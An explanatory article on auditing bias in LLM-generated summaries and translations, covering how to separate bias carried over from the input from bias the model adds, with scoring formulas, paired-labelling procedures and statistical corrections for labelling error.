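# Separating bias in the input from bias added by the model when auditing generated text

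## Where bias in a generated text can come from

A large language model can produce biased text when it summarises, translates or rewrites a document, or answers questions from it. The bias may come from the document, the model, or both. Auditors can seldom tell which from the output alone, so they compare it with the input.

Language models already condense long case notes into short summaries in the US and the UK, according to *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. If a nurse called a patient "difficult" in the notes, the model may repeat or omit the word in its summary. It may also call a patient difficult when the notes say only that the patient twice turned down a scan. A doctor who reads only the summary cannot tell whether the judgement was the nurse's or the model's.

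There is some reason to worry about the word "difficult" itself. *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* treats "difficult patient" as one category of stigmatizing language, and links that category and one other to higher odds of complications at birth, up to nearly double for postpartum haemorrhage. This is only an association, and a complicated birth may well lead staff to write harsher notes. But *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that staff also copy such terms from one note into the next. A word introduced in one summary may therefore become part of the source for a later one.

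### The input and the model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the input and the tokens already written, and a sampling rule picks one. For an input x and an output of n tokens y1 to yn:

P(y1, …, yn | x) = P(y1 | x; θ) × P(y2 | x, y1; θ) × … × P(yn | x, y1, …, yn−1; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The input x is everything the model receives when it is used: the source text or data, the instruction, and any documents that a search step retrieves (as in retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The training data are not part of x and affect the output only through θ.

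Input-driven bias is bias in the output that was already in the input x. Generation-driven bias is bias the model adds, whether the cause is the training data, the training method or the sampling rule. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, made the same distinction for summaries, between "input driven" and "summarizer driven" bias. Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore the context they receive when it conflicts with what they learned in training. A summary can therefore be biased even when its source is neutral.

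Training data are only one source of bias in generated text. In *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021) surveyed the early research and ran an experiment on three models of the time (GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet), changing only the method of picking the next token. On the measures where zero means no bias, beam search, which keeps several high-probability candidate texts and returns the best, scored as least biased. Methods that draw at random from the most likely tokens scored as most biased. Beam search also produces the least varied text, and Sheng and colleagues warn that this may account for part of the gap. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reviewed evidence that models exaggerate the biases of their training data and sometimes show new ones, including preferences among invented social groups about which no prior prejudice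 could exist.

Bias added by the model is hard to trace to its training data. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that a search of the examples used in one stage of training could trace only a small fraction of biased answers to a single example. An auditor who can show that the model added a bias usually lacks the evidence to show where the model got it.

The terms "inherited" and "amplified" bias can be misleading here because some researchers use them to compare a model with its training data, rather than an output with its input. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) does this for a model of clinical language, and concludes that most of the bias it measured came from the model rather than the corpus. That finding is about θ and has no bearing on whether a particular summary was fair to a particular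 note.

### Fixing the definition

Bias here means unequal or demeaning treatment of a group, or political slant. The unequal treatment part follows a common definition for computer systems, quoted in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), under which a biased system will "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. Political slant can be defined as a political leaning that a text conveys through framing, tone or evaluative language. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* and rate slant on a five-point scale from far left to far right.

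An audit needs narrower definitions than these. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should narrow a contested concept into an explicit definition before building the instrument that measures it. Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator chooses the groups, lists observable patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, and then counts them. Separating definition from measurement lets people who are not engineers, including members of the groups concerned, dispute the definition before it is built into software.

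A more pressing reason to define bias early, when auditing inputs against outputs, is that the definition can change how the same pair of texts is classified. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a rubric that physicians use to grade AI summaries of patient notes. It illustrates good synthesis with a patient whose long-term blood sugar is 9.2%, who takes metformin and who reports not following dietary advice. The example summary condenses this to "poorly controlled diabetes due to suboptimal adherence". However, *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* lists "poorly controlled", when said of patients, as language that blames them for their illness. An auditor following the rubric would reward the summary, while one checking for stigmatizing language would record that the model had added stigma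 to a neutral note.

Published word lists do not settle which terms are stigmatizing. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons*, compared four lists of stigmatizing clinical terms and found 321 distinct terms. Of these, 45 appeared in at least two lists, including "difficult patient", and only three ("unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent") appeared in all four. Long lists also flag a lot of ordinary medical language. When Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, ran a list of 251 terms over AI-drafted notes, the word "control" made up about a third of the matches.

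The auditor also has to say what an unbiased output would look like. If an article mentions nine men and one woman, a standard of equal outcomes would require the summariser to give men and women equal space, which means correcting the article. Steen and Markert reject this standard for summaries because it conflicts with reporting the source faithfully. They ask that a summariser reflect its input without amplifying any bias in it, and acknowledge that this is an assumption about what users want. The distinction between input-driven and generation-driven bias depends mostly on that assumption. Someone who thinks a summariser should correct its sources will count a slur repeated from the source as the system's failure.

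### The four pairs, and what they leave out

With a definition in hand, the auditor judges the input and the output separately. Four results are possible.

| The notes | The summary | Name of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Describe two refused scans | Describes two refused scans | Both neutral |
| Call the patient difficult | Calls the patient difficult | Carried over |
| Describe two refused scans | Calls the patient difficult | Added |
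| Call the patient difficult | Describes two refused scans | Removed |

These names describe where a bias appears, not what caused it. A model that calls most patients difficult when a scan has been refused would have done so here even if the nurse had not, but the pair would still be labelled "carried over". Removing a bias is also not always an improvement. A summary that leaves out a column's partisanship misreports the column. Faithfulness is separate from fairness, just as it is separate from truth. For example, the physicians' rubric does not count a clinician's mistake as fabrication when the model repeats it.

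Several kinds of cases don't fit the table well. The most common is amplification, such as when the word "difficult" appears once in the notes, in passing, and the summary opens with it. A yes-or-no label classes this bias as "carried over", although the model has plainly contributed to it. A graded scale captures more of the model's contribution.

A model can also carry bias from its input into its output without repeating the biased wording. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models clinical vignettes in neutral and stigmatizing versions, with identical vital signs and laboratory results, and asked for a treatment decision. A single stigmatizing sentence was enough to shift decisions, often towards less aggressive care. An answer such as "continue current plan of care" contains no offensive term, so an auditor who checks only vocabulary would mark the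 bias as removed even when it had affected the treatment decision.

A neutral input can also trigger a stereotype. Steen and Markert show a male and a female version of a news text about a company executive. When the executive was named Melissa Levin, one summariser wrote that she was the company's first female executive, which the article did not say. This hallucination (output that the input does not support) appeared only with the woman's name. *AdvSumm* (2025) describes a similar fault, in which a summariser attaches a nationality to a person because of a name such as Minh Nguyen. Such bias is generation-driven because the name itself is not biased, but it would not have appeared without that input.

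Ambiguous inputs are harder to classify. The English word "nurse" doesn't specify gender, but a Spanish translation has to use *enfermera* or *enfermero*, and neither is an error. Bias shows only across many sentences, if the translator repeatedly makes nurses female and doctors male. An auditor must still decide whether to compare that pattern with an even split or with the gender split in the actual workforce.

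Finally, the model may be instructed to slant the text. *BiasScope* (2026) includes a prompt that directs a model to work a given bias into a text through tone and emphasis without naming it. Because the instruction is part of the input, the resulting bias is input-driven even when the source text is unbiased. The instruction and the data can also interact. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) told five models to favour female or male students when predicting exam results. On mathematics data, where female students passed more often, the pro-female instruction had the larger effect (a mean bias score of 0.246, against 0.095 for the pro-male instruction). On Portuguese-language data, where male students passed more often, the pro-male instruction had the larger effect for all five models. Assigning a share of that bias to the instruction alone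 would be rather arbitrary.

### Transforming a source and continuing a prompt

Sheng and colleagues divided generation tasks into those that continue a prompt, such as autocomplete and dialogue, and those that transform a text, such as translation and rewriting. Much of the early work on bias studied continuation, for example by having a model complete "the woman worked as" and "the man worked as" and comparing the results. These prompts are a few words long and pass no judgement on anyone, so the stereotypes in the completions almost certainly come from the model. The situation is similar when a chatbot answers from memory, because there is no source document that could have introduced the bias. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, reported that all 14 models in a test used stigmatizing terms in answers about alcohol and substance use, more often in longer answers.

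A summary has a source text, which limits the people and facts it can properly mention and so gives the auditor a standard that autocomplete lacks. But any biased sentence may have come from the source rather than the model, so asking where the bias came from matters more for summaries, translations and reports written from data. Answers based on retrieved documents fall between autocomplete and summaries. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) divides such an answer into content that is entailed by the supplied context and content that is not. Only the entailed content can be checked as a transformation of the source.

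In 2021, Sheng and colleagues listed summarisation among the tasks with little research on societal bias. Xia and colleagues have since compared 41,331 browser-generated summaries with the original news articles.

### Automated journalism

In *Automated Journalism as a Source of and a Diagnostic Device for Bias*, Leppänen, Tuulonen and Sirén-Heikel (2020) give a clear early analysis of how bias enters news stories that programs generate from data such as election results or house prices. They start from a standard division of the work into deciding what to say, deciding how to say it, and producing grammatical sentences. They reason that if the data are sound but the story is biased, the fault lies in content selection or word choice.

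A text can be biased in which facts it includes, even when every fact is correct. For example, a crime report may give a suspect's ethnicity only when the suspect belongs to a minority, or a crash report may give the driver's sex only when the driver is a woman. Unequal counts alone don't prove that the selection is biased. If 99 of 100 politicians are men, a program that chooses which politicians to quote at random will still quote mostly men.

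Bias can also come from the wording of a single sentence. Unemployment can "increase" or "rocket", and a 17-year-old offender can be called a "boy" or a "young man". "A pedestrian ended up being hit by a car" leaves out the driver, while "a driver ran over a pedestrian" mentions the driver first.

Bias can arise without anyone intending it. Leppänen and colleagues imagine a program that covers the housing market and treats the largest price changes as the most newsworthy. If prices rise by 5% everywhere, a home worth 1,000,000 gains 50,000 and a home worth 200,000 gains 10,000, so the program writes about rich districts even though no rule mentions wealth or class. Programs that learn from past articles pick up whatever biases those articles contain, and deleting a sensitive variable may not help, because a name or a postcode can stand in for it.

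They contrast these faults with an ice hockey program that reports only on men's leagues because nobody feeds it the women's results. Supplying those results would fix the hockey program, whereas the housing program needs a different rule. Their examples are mostly hypothetical and they tested no system, so the analysis shows how bias could enter but not how often it does. They also decline to say whether a program is biased if it only reflects an unequal society. People have to judge whether a detected skew is acceptable.

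How much an auditor can find out depends on their access to the system. If they have the source code of a rule-based program, they can read the rules and look for suspect ones. Reading a large learned model is of little use, even if the model is open, because it is so complex. If the operator cooperates, the auditor can run the same data twice, changing the candidates' genders the second time, and compare the stories. If the auditor has only the outputs, the task is the same as studying human journalism. For this situation, Leppänen and colleagues hypothesize that an auditor could train a separate language model on the program's stories and probe that model as a stand-in.

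Today's commercial summarisers often give auditors only partial access. Xia and colleagues could not see inside the browsers they studied, but they could choose the articles and collect the summaries. An outsider with this access cannot see any standing instruction that the company sends with each article. If the company uses such an instruction to request a softer tone or a particular emphasis, the effect is input-driven by definition, but an auditor comparing only the article and the summary cannot distinguish it from something the model did by itself.

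## Comparing overall rates in inputs and outputs

In the simplest audit, the auditor counts how often each group or opinion appears across all the outputs, then measures how far those shares are from a reference. This takes little effort and requires no access to the model. The hard part is choosing the reference, because a bad choice can hide a model's bias or make a neutral model look biased.

### Word lists and equal shares

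The HELM benchmark, described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), measures gender bias with two fixed lists of words. The male list includes "he", "son", "father" and "uncle", and the female list has their counterparts. For each group g, the auditor counts every appearance of a word on that group's list across all the outputs. Dividing by the total for all groups gives the observed share, P_obs(g). The bias score is the total variation distance between the observed shares and the reference shares:

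score = ½ × Σ |P_obs(g) − P_ref(g)|, summed over the groups g

HELM's reference gives every group an equal share, which for men and women means ½ each. In its worked example, a model's outputs contain five male words and two female ones, so the score is ½ × (|5/7 − 1/2| + |2/7 − 1/2|), or 0.214. With two groups, the two differences are the same size, so the score is the gap between the male share in the outputs (here 71%) and the male share in the reference (50%). It can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when the outputs mention only one of the two groups. The score has no sign, so the auditor has to check the counts to see which group was mentioned more.

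A variant of the score tests for stereotypes by using only the outputs that contain a chosen word. In the same example, the outputs that mention a mathematician contain three male words and one female word, which gives a score of 0.25.

Word lists measure representation only roughly because they count words rather than people. An output that calls one man "he" ten times outweighs one that gives nine women's names once each. A summariser that replaces pronouns with names can change the score without leaving anybody out. HELM's lists for race consist of surnames and cover only white, Hispanic and Asian people. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* also warns that such counts can be brittle, partly because writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse".

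### Using the input as the reference

HELM applied this score to summaries of news articles from two standard collections, CNN/DM and XSum. Steen and Markert counted words from the same lists in the articles themselves and found that 62% of the gendered words in CNN/DM and 74% of those in XSum were male. A summariser that kept exactly the same proportions would therefore score 0.12 on CNN/DM and 0.24 on XSum without adding any bias.

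Their correction keeps the formula but sets the reference, P_ref(g), to the group's share of the gendered words in the input articles. A score of zero now means that the summaries have the same mix as the articles. An auditor needs this comparison to find out what the model added, but it doesn't show whether a summary ought to mirror its source.

### A test with known answers

To see how well the correction works, Steen and Markert wrote four simple summarisers, so that they knew in advance which one was biased. Each program copies whole sentences from the article:

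- **Random** picks three sentences at random.
- **Lead** takes the first three sentences.
- **Topic** uses keywords such as "league" and "husband" to sort articles into sport, family or neither. It then picks six random sentences from a sport article, one from a family article and three from any other. It never looks at gender.
- **Sexist** picks three sentences. In sport articles it chooses those with the most male words, in family articles those with the most female words, and elsewhere it picks at random.

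These are the results on CNN/DM. The male shares follow from the scores.

| Summariser | Male share of gendered words | Score against equal shares | Score against input shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 65% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Lead | about 62% | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Topic | about 76% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Sexist | about 52% | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The sexist program gets the best score of the four when measured against equal shares, because its two biases nearly cancel out. Only 14% of the gendered words in the sport articles are female, so the program has few to remove there. In the family articles the figure is 49%, which leaves plenty of room to add more. The program adds more female words to the family summaries than it removes from the sport summaries, and the total happens to end up close to 50%.

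The correction moves the reference from 50% to 62% male. Random and Lead, which by construction cannot amplify bias, now score 0.02 and 0.00, while Sexist rises to 0.10. This ranks the three programs correctly. But an auditor who checked the counts to interpret the 0.10 would find more women in the summaries than in the articles, and might well report a bias in women's favour.

The correction fails for the topic program, which scores 0.14, worse than the sexist program, although it does not use gender to select sentences. An example with one sport article and one family article shows why, assuming the proportions above and one gendered word in every sentence. Three random sentences from each article would give an expected male share of (86% + 51%) / 2, or about 69%. Six from the sport article and one from the family article would give (6 × 86% + 51%) / 7, or 81%. The selection does not favor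 men within either article, but the male share rises because more of the output comes from sport, and sport articles mostly mention men.

This is confounding because gender is correlated with topic in the inputs, so a preference for a topic looks like a preference for a gender. The same thing happened on XSum, where Topic scored 0.05 and Sexist scored 0.04 after the correction.

The topic program may not be harmless, because its readers would see fewer women than the articles mention. It resembles the housing program that Leppänen and colleagues imagined, which wrote about rich districts because it looked for large price changes. The remedy would be to change how much space the topic program gives to sport, since it doesn't choose between men and women.

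Computing the score separately for each topic solves this problem if the auditor knows which topics matter. In the simulation the auditor does know, and within sport articles alone, the topic program should score close to zero and the sexist program should not. Real news contains many more associations. Steen and Markert divided the articles by whether male or female words were more common and compared the vocabulary of the two groups. "League", "season" and "club" were associated with the male group, and "baby" and "husband" with the female group, all with z-scores of about 30 on CNN/DM, where a value of 2 would normally count as significant. An auditor can only separate out the associations they have thought of, so Steen and Markert altered the names in the articles instead.

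### Summaries of many opinions

The same kind of comparison applies when a model condenses many reviews, posts or comments into one text. The usual standard is proportional representation. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the summary having the same distribution of views as the input documents. If 60% of the reviews are positive, 60% of the summary's content should be too. Here too, some researchers compare with equal shares instead. *MODS* (2025) reports both measures, calling closeness to an equal split of views "fairness" and closeness to the input's split "faithfulness".

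Opinions often have an order, which total variation distance ignores. Suppose every reviewer is mildly positive. A summary that presents them all as neutral and one that presents them all as furious would both score 1, the maximum. Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, use the Wasserstein-1 distance instead, which is the average distance that opinions would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other:

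W₁ = Σ |F_out(s) − F_ref(s)| × step size

F(s) is the share of opinions at or below point s, and the sum runs over every point on the scale except the last. Their scale has seven points, from −30 to +30 in steps of 10. Mistaking an opinion for its neighbour counts as an error of 10, and mistaking the most positive for the most negative counts as an error of 60.

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) collected 742 political news articles about 181 events, each covered by left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. They had 13 open models summarise the coverage. When each side supplied a third of the input articles, centrist content made up 4.1% to 22.3% of the output, and right-leaning content made up 37.5% to 65.6%.

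The apparent shift away from the centre may not come from the models, because Huang and colleagues measured the inputs and outputs differently. They gave each article its publisher's rating but used a classifier to rate the summaries from their text. If that classifier rarely labels anything as centrist, all 13 models would appear to drop centrist content even if they copied their sources word for word. Running the classifier on the articles as well would help to show whether this happened. The differences between models are more convincing, since every model received the same articles and the same classifier rated all the summaries. Gemma-3 27B's output was 65.6% right-leaning and Qwen2.5 1.5B's was 39.4%, so at least some of the slant probably came from the models.

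The same study illustrates how much the choice of reference matters. On the full collection, the two models closest to equal shares (Gemma-3 12B and Qwen2.5 72B) were the two furthest from the shares in the input. The choice of reference may not be the only reason, because one score used labels for single sentences and the other used the classifier's confidence about the whole summary. Still, an auditor who used only equal shares as the reference would have picked Gemma-3 12B, which ranked twelfth of the 13 models against the shares in the input.

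In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) deliberately varied the mix of opinions in 900 sets of political tweets and 900 sets of product reviews. A third of the sets were split evenly between two views, and the rest were split 75 to 25 in one direction or the other. Five models from OpenAI and Meta failed a test of balance in 55% to 58% of cases when given a plain request for a summary. Adding "be fair with your output" to the request changed the failure rate by about two percentage points at most, and raised it for one model. Some failures may be due to arithmetic, since a summary of five statements cannot be split 75 to 25.

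*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) instead scores how well a summary represents each contributor's own opinion. Its data come from 3,000 people in the US, 300 for each of ten questions on technology, social media and public policy. Across 18 models, the summaries systematically under-represented minority views. A smaller model trained on human ratings produced the scores, which had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's judgements. That was well above the best general-purpose model tested (about 0.20), but the scores are still noisy.

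### When matching proportions makes a worse summary

Proportional representation has its own problem because people repeat each other. Li and colleagues give an example in which 67% of reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the other 33% are negative and spread over four. To keep the proportions, a summary has to repeat a positive point or leave out several negative ones. A summary that makes each point once is more useful but gets a worse score. Counting statements also ignores words such as "most" and "a few". "Most guests loved the view, but a few complained about noise" conveys the balance of opinion quite well, yet it counts as one positive statement and one negative.

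Their alternative, Equal Coverage, asks how well the summary covers each document. A separate language model estimates the probability that a given document supports a given statement in the summary. Averaging over all documents and statements gives p, and averaging over only the documents with view k gives p_k. With K views, the score for one summary is:

EC = (1/K) × Σ |p − p_k|

A score of zero means that documents of every view are equally likely to support the summary's statements. One positive statement can cover twenty similar reviews, so repetition no longer distorts the result. Li and colleagues showed annotators 25 summaries on which the two measures disagreed, and the annotators agreed with Equal Coverage on 17. The sample is modest, and agreement between annotators was only moderate.

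### Which input?

When a system searches for documents before generating text, an auditor can compare the output with either the retrieved documents or the full collection. Thakur and colleagues describe a hotel where 60% of reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. A search that ranks reviews by similarity to the question tends to favour the larger group. If nine of the ten reviews it retrieves are satisfied, and the model summarises those ten accurately, the summary will show no shift from the retrieved reviews but a large shift from the full set. This skew counts as input-driven because retrieved documents are part of the model's input. It still misleads the reader, and an auditor who has only the retrieved reviews could not detect it.

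In tests on Yelp hotel reviews, an ordinary search selected 20 reviews at a distance of 13.6 from the full set of opinions about the hotel, or more than one step of the scale per review. Part of this distance came from poor searching, since only 40% of the selected reviews were about the right hotel. Discarding the others cut the distance by 46%. Choosing among the remaining reviews to match the full set reduced it to 2.8.

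### Net shifts

Suppose that a model summarises 1,000 sets of patient notes, that 200 of the originals call the patient difficult, and that 200 of the summaries do too. The model may have carried over every case. It may also have removed the word from 100 patients and added it to 100 others. Since the input rate is the carried-over cases plus the removed ones, and the output rate is the carried-over cases plus the added ones:

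output rate − input rate = added − removed

Comparing overall rates shows only the net change in bias. If the rate rises by five percentage points and the labels are accurate, the model must have added bias in at least 5% of cases. If the rate stays the same, the model may have added bias in no cases, or added it in many and removed it in equally many.

This kind of cancelling occurs in real systems. Li and colleagues pair Equal Coverage with Coverage Parity, a score for a whole collection of summaries. Coverage Parity averages the over- and under-coverage of each view across the collection before taking absolute values, so errors in opposite directions offset each other. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) describes later work that trained models to improve on both scores. On Amazon reviews, the training cut the collection-wide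 skew of Llama 3.1 by 78% (from 1.89 to 0.42), but the average unfairness of its individual summaries by only 14% (from 7.95 to 6.87). An auditor who looked only at the collection-wide score would have concluded that the problem was mostly solved, even though most of the imbalance in individual summaries remained.

Even a clear net shift doesn't show what caused it. In the 2024 tests, all 13 models over-represented left-leaning posts when summarising tweets, but ten of them over-represented right-leaning articles when summarising news. A fixed political preference in the models would not easily explain both results. On Amazon reviews, all 13 leaned towards negative opinions overall, but the skew depended on the input, because most models tended to exaggerate whichever opinion was already in the majority. A larger share of negative reviews in the input would therefore have made the same models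 look more negative, so Li and colleagues had to balance their samples.

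## How to label each input and its output separately

In paired labelling, an auditor judges each input and its output separately by the same criteria. This shows how much bias a model adds, not only the net shift. Paired labelling takes much more work than comparing overall rates, and labelling mistakes distort its results more.

Several of the steps below follow general advice on analysing mistakes in generated text from van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021), in *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (NLG is natural language generation). They left bias out of their scheme because they saw it as a property of a whole collection of outputs. Some bias is like this, such as a translator making most nurses female, and paired labelling would miss it. Paired labelling works for bias that a labeller can point to in a single text, such as a patient being called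 difficult.

### The procedure

1. Choose the unit: a document, a sentence or a single claim. Documents are quickest to label, but one label can hide a swap. If an article sneers at one party and its summary sneers at the other, both texts are biased and the pair looks carried over.
2. Write one set of criteria for inputs and outputs, with definitions, examples and borderline cases. The criteria should cover quotations, because a summary may state as fact an insult that the article only quoted. Try them on a small sample and revise them until labellers mostly agree.
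3. Shuffle the inputs and outputs together and remove anything that shows which is which, such as bylines, bullet points and stock opening phrases. Give every labeller a mix of both. If one person labels the inputs and a stricter person labels the outputs, the model will seem to add bias.
4. Have at least two people label each text, or at least a sample large enough to measure how often they agree.
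5. Once the labels are final, match each biased passage in the output to the input passages it draws on. If one of those has the same bias, the bias was carried over. If they are all neutral, or if nothing in the input matches, the model added it. Then work in the other direction, from each biased input passage to the output.
6. Count the pairs that were carried over, added, removed or neutral throughout.
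7. Test whether the changes are larger than chance would produce.

Matching has to wait until step 5 because it reveals which text is the input, and that knowledge can affect judgments. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people and 13 AI models which of two passages better matched a literary style, one from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and the other from GPT-4. With accurate authorship labels, people chose the GPT-4 passage 47.8% of the time. With the labels reversed, they chose it 61.5% of the time. For the AI models, the figures were 29.8% and 64.1%.

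Judgments of literary style are unusually open to suggestion, and naming the source can have a far smaller effect on other judgments. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports shifts of less than 1% when models rated their agreement with statements attributed to a person or to an AI. Still, hiding the source takes little effort, so there is little reason to skip it.

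### The table of pairs

Suppose an auditor labels 1,000 pairs, and for now that every label is correct.

| | Output biased | Output neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input biased | 210 (carried over) | 90 (removed) | 300 |
| Input neutral | 35 (added) | 665 (both neutral) | 700 |
| Total | 245 | 755 | 1,000 |

Three rates describe the model's behaviour:

- carry-over rate = carried over / biased inputs = 210/300 = 70%
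- removal rate = removed / biased inputs = 90/300 = 30%
- addition rate = added / neutral inputs = 35/700 = 5%

Biased texts fall from 30% of the inputs to 24.5% of the outputs, so a comparison of overall rates would show only an improvement. Yet 35 of the 245 biased outputs, or one in seven, had a neutral input. The model left the people described in those 35 texts worse off, even though it removed the bias from 90 others.

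The "one in seven" figure depends on the inputs as well as the model. If only 50 of the 1,000 inputs were biased, the same model would carry over 35 cases and add about 48, which is more than half of the biased outputs. Auditors should therefore compare the three rates when models are tested on different collections.

### Testing the difference

McNemar's test is the usual test for paired yes-or-no labels. It ignores the pairs whose two labels agree. If the model were equally likely to add and to remove bias, each remaining pair would be like a coin toss, and the test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

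z = (removed − added) / √(removed + added) = (90 − 35) / √125 = 4.9

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value at least as extreme as 4.9 would do so less than once in a million times. The fall in bias is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

But this tests only the net shift, so the addition rate needs its own error range, which is roughly 3.4% to 6.6% here.

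When few pairs change, the choice of test version can change the conclusion. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example in which 16 of 161 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.033, while the exact version gives 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives 0.035 here. Across 9,595 simulated conditions, its false-positive rate never exceeded 5%, and it missed fewer real differences than the exact test.

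The Wilcoxon signed-rank test does a similar job for graded labels, such as a five-point scale of political slant. Xia and colleagues used both tests in their audit of browser summaries.

These tests treat every pair as independent, which is wrong when the unit is a sentence and each document supplies many. A remedy used in *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, where each patient and relative answered several questions, is to combine the pairs within each cluster first. For document k with n_k pairs, let d_k = (removed − added) / n_k. Then:

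χ² = (Σ d_k)² / Σ d_k²

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Labels from the same person are not independent, because a strict labeller is strict throughout. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) warns that ordinary tests produce too many false positives when each person judges several summaries from the same system.

### What labelling errors do

Now suppose that 300 of 1,000 inputs are biased and the model changes nothing at all. The labeller misses 10% of biased texts and wrongly flags 5% of neutral ones, and an error on the input makes an error on the output no more likely. On average, the labels come out like this:

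| | Output labelled biased | Output labelled neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input labelled biased | 245 | 60 | 305 |
| Input labelled neutral | 60 | 635 | 695 |
| Total | 305 | 695 | 1,000 |

The model neither removed nor added bias, but it appears to have removed it from 20% of the inputs labelled biased (60/305) and added it to 9% of those labelled neutral (60/695). Of the 60 apparent additions, 27 are biased texts that the labeller missed in the input and caught in the output. The other 33 are neutral texts that the labeller wrongly flagged only in the output.

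The overall rates are nearly right, at 30.5% for both inputs and outputs, because the errors cancel. *Estimating Gross Labor-Force Flows* (Abowd and Zellner, 1985) describes the same problem in US employment statistics, which follow people from one month to the next. An error and its later correction both count as changes. The paper's adjustment reduced the estimated movements between employment, unemployment and being outside the labour force by 8% to 49%.

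An auditor therefore has to report the raw counts in both directions. Reporting only the additions would make a harmless model appear to add bias to one neutral text in eleven, and reporting only the removals would make it appear to remove bias from a fifth of the biased texts. Two counts of about 60 show no net change, and noise could account for all the apparent additions and removals, but a model could also really add and remove bias equally often.

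The same labeller would also distort the first example. The auditor would count about 128 removals and 81 additions instead of the true 90 and 35, and would attribute nearly a third of the biased outputs to the model. The net reduction would change much less, from 55 to 47.

Independent labelling errors are close to a worst case for creating false changes between input and output. If a labeller misreads a phrase in the input and the model copies it, the labeller will probably misread it again, and the pair will count as carried over. Abowd and Zellner note that perfectly correlated errors create no false changes. When a summary rewords its source, the errors are probably partly correlated.

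Choosing inputs because they looked biased can also make a model seem to remove bias. Some of those inputs looked biased only because of a labelling error, so a fresh label will tend to be milder even if the text is unchanged, an effect called regression to the mean. *The need to control for regression to the mean* gives the example of blood pressure. Patients with extreme readings tend to be closer to average the next time, whether or not they were treated. An auditor who tests a model only on flagged articles sees the 20% false removal rate from the table and has no additions to compare it with. The auditor can avoid this by labelling the selected inputs again and using only the new labels as the baseline.

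### Measuring and correcting the errors

The most direct check for labelling errors is to mix exact copies of some inputs in with the outputs. Any bias recorded as added or removed between an input and its copy is a labelling error. The copies should go to different labellers, or to the same ones much later, so that nobody recognises them.

Poterba and Summers (1986), in *Reporting Errors and Labor Market Dynamics*, used a similar check that was already built into the US employment survey. Staff interviewed some people again about a week later and asked about the same week as before. Of those first recorded as unemployed, 16% were recorded the second time as not in the labour force. From one month to the next, 21% apparently made that move, so error could account for most of it.

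The survey is also a good argument for hiding the first label from whoever gives the second. About 3% of people were classified differently the second time when interviewers could see the original answers, compared with 5.4% when they could not. Poterba and Summers suspected that some interviewers had used the first answers as a guide, which saved them the work of resolving differences.

If the auditor knows the labeller's error rates, it is possible to correct the totals. Let r be the share of biased texts that the labeller catches (its sensitivity) and f the share of neutral texts it wrongly flags. Then:

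true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

In the second example this gives (0.305 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.30, which is correct. With independent errors, the same reasoning extends to pairs:

true carried-over share = (C − f × I − f × O + f²) / (r − f)²

C is the share of pairs in which both the input and the output are labelled biased, I is the share of inputs labelled biased, and O is the share of outputs labelled biased. Subtracting the result from the corrected output rate gives the additions. This gives 35 for the first example, which is the true value, and zero for the second.

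The estimates of r and f come from a sample with trusted labels, and they are imprecise if the sample is small. If a labeller flags 5 of 100 neutral texts, the real rate could be from about 2% to 11%. False flags matter most when real additions are rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work through such a case for the image-sharing site Pinterest. If one item in a thousand breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, about half of its flags are mistakes. It is often affordable to have experts recheck every apparent addition, but they should recheck the apparent removals too, or the comparison will favour the model.

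The auditor also needs to measure the labeller's error rates separately for inputs and outputs. Suppose the labeller catches 80% of biased articles, which are long, and 90% of biased summaries, and wrongly flags 5% of neutral texts of either kind. If 30% of the articles are biased and the model neither adds nor removes bias, the measured rate of bias still rises from 27.5% in the articles to 30.5% in the summaries.

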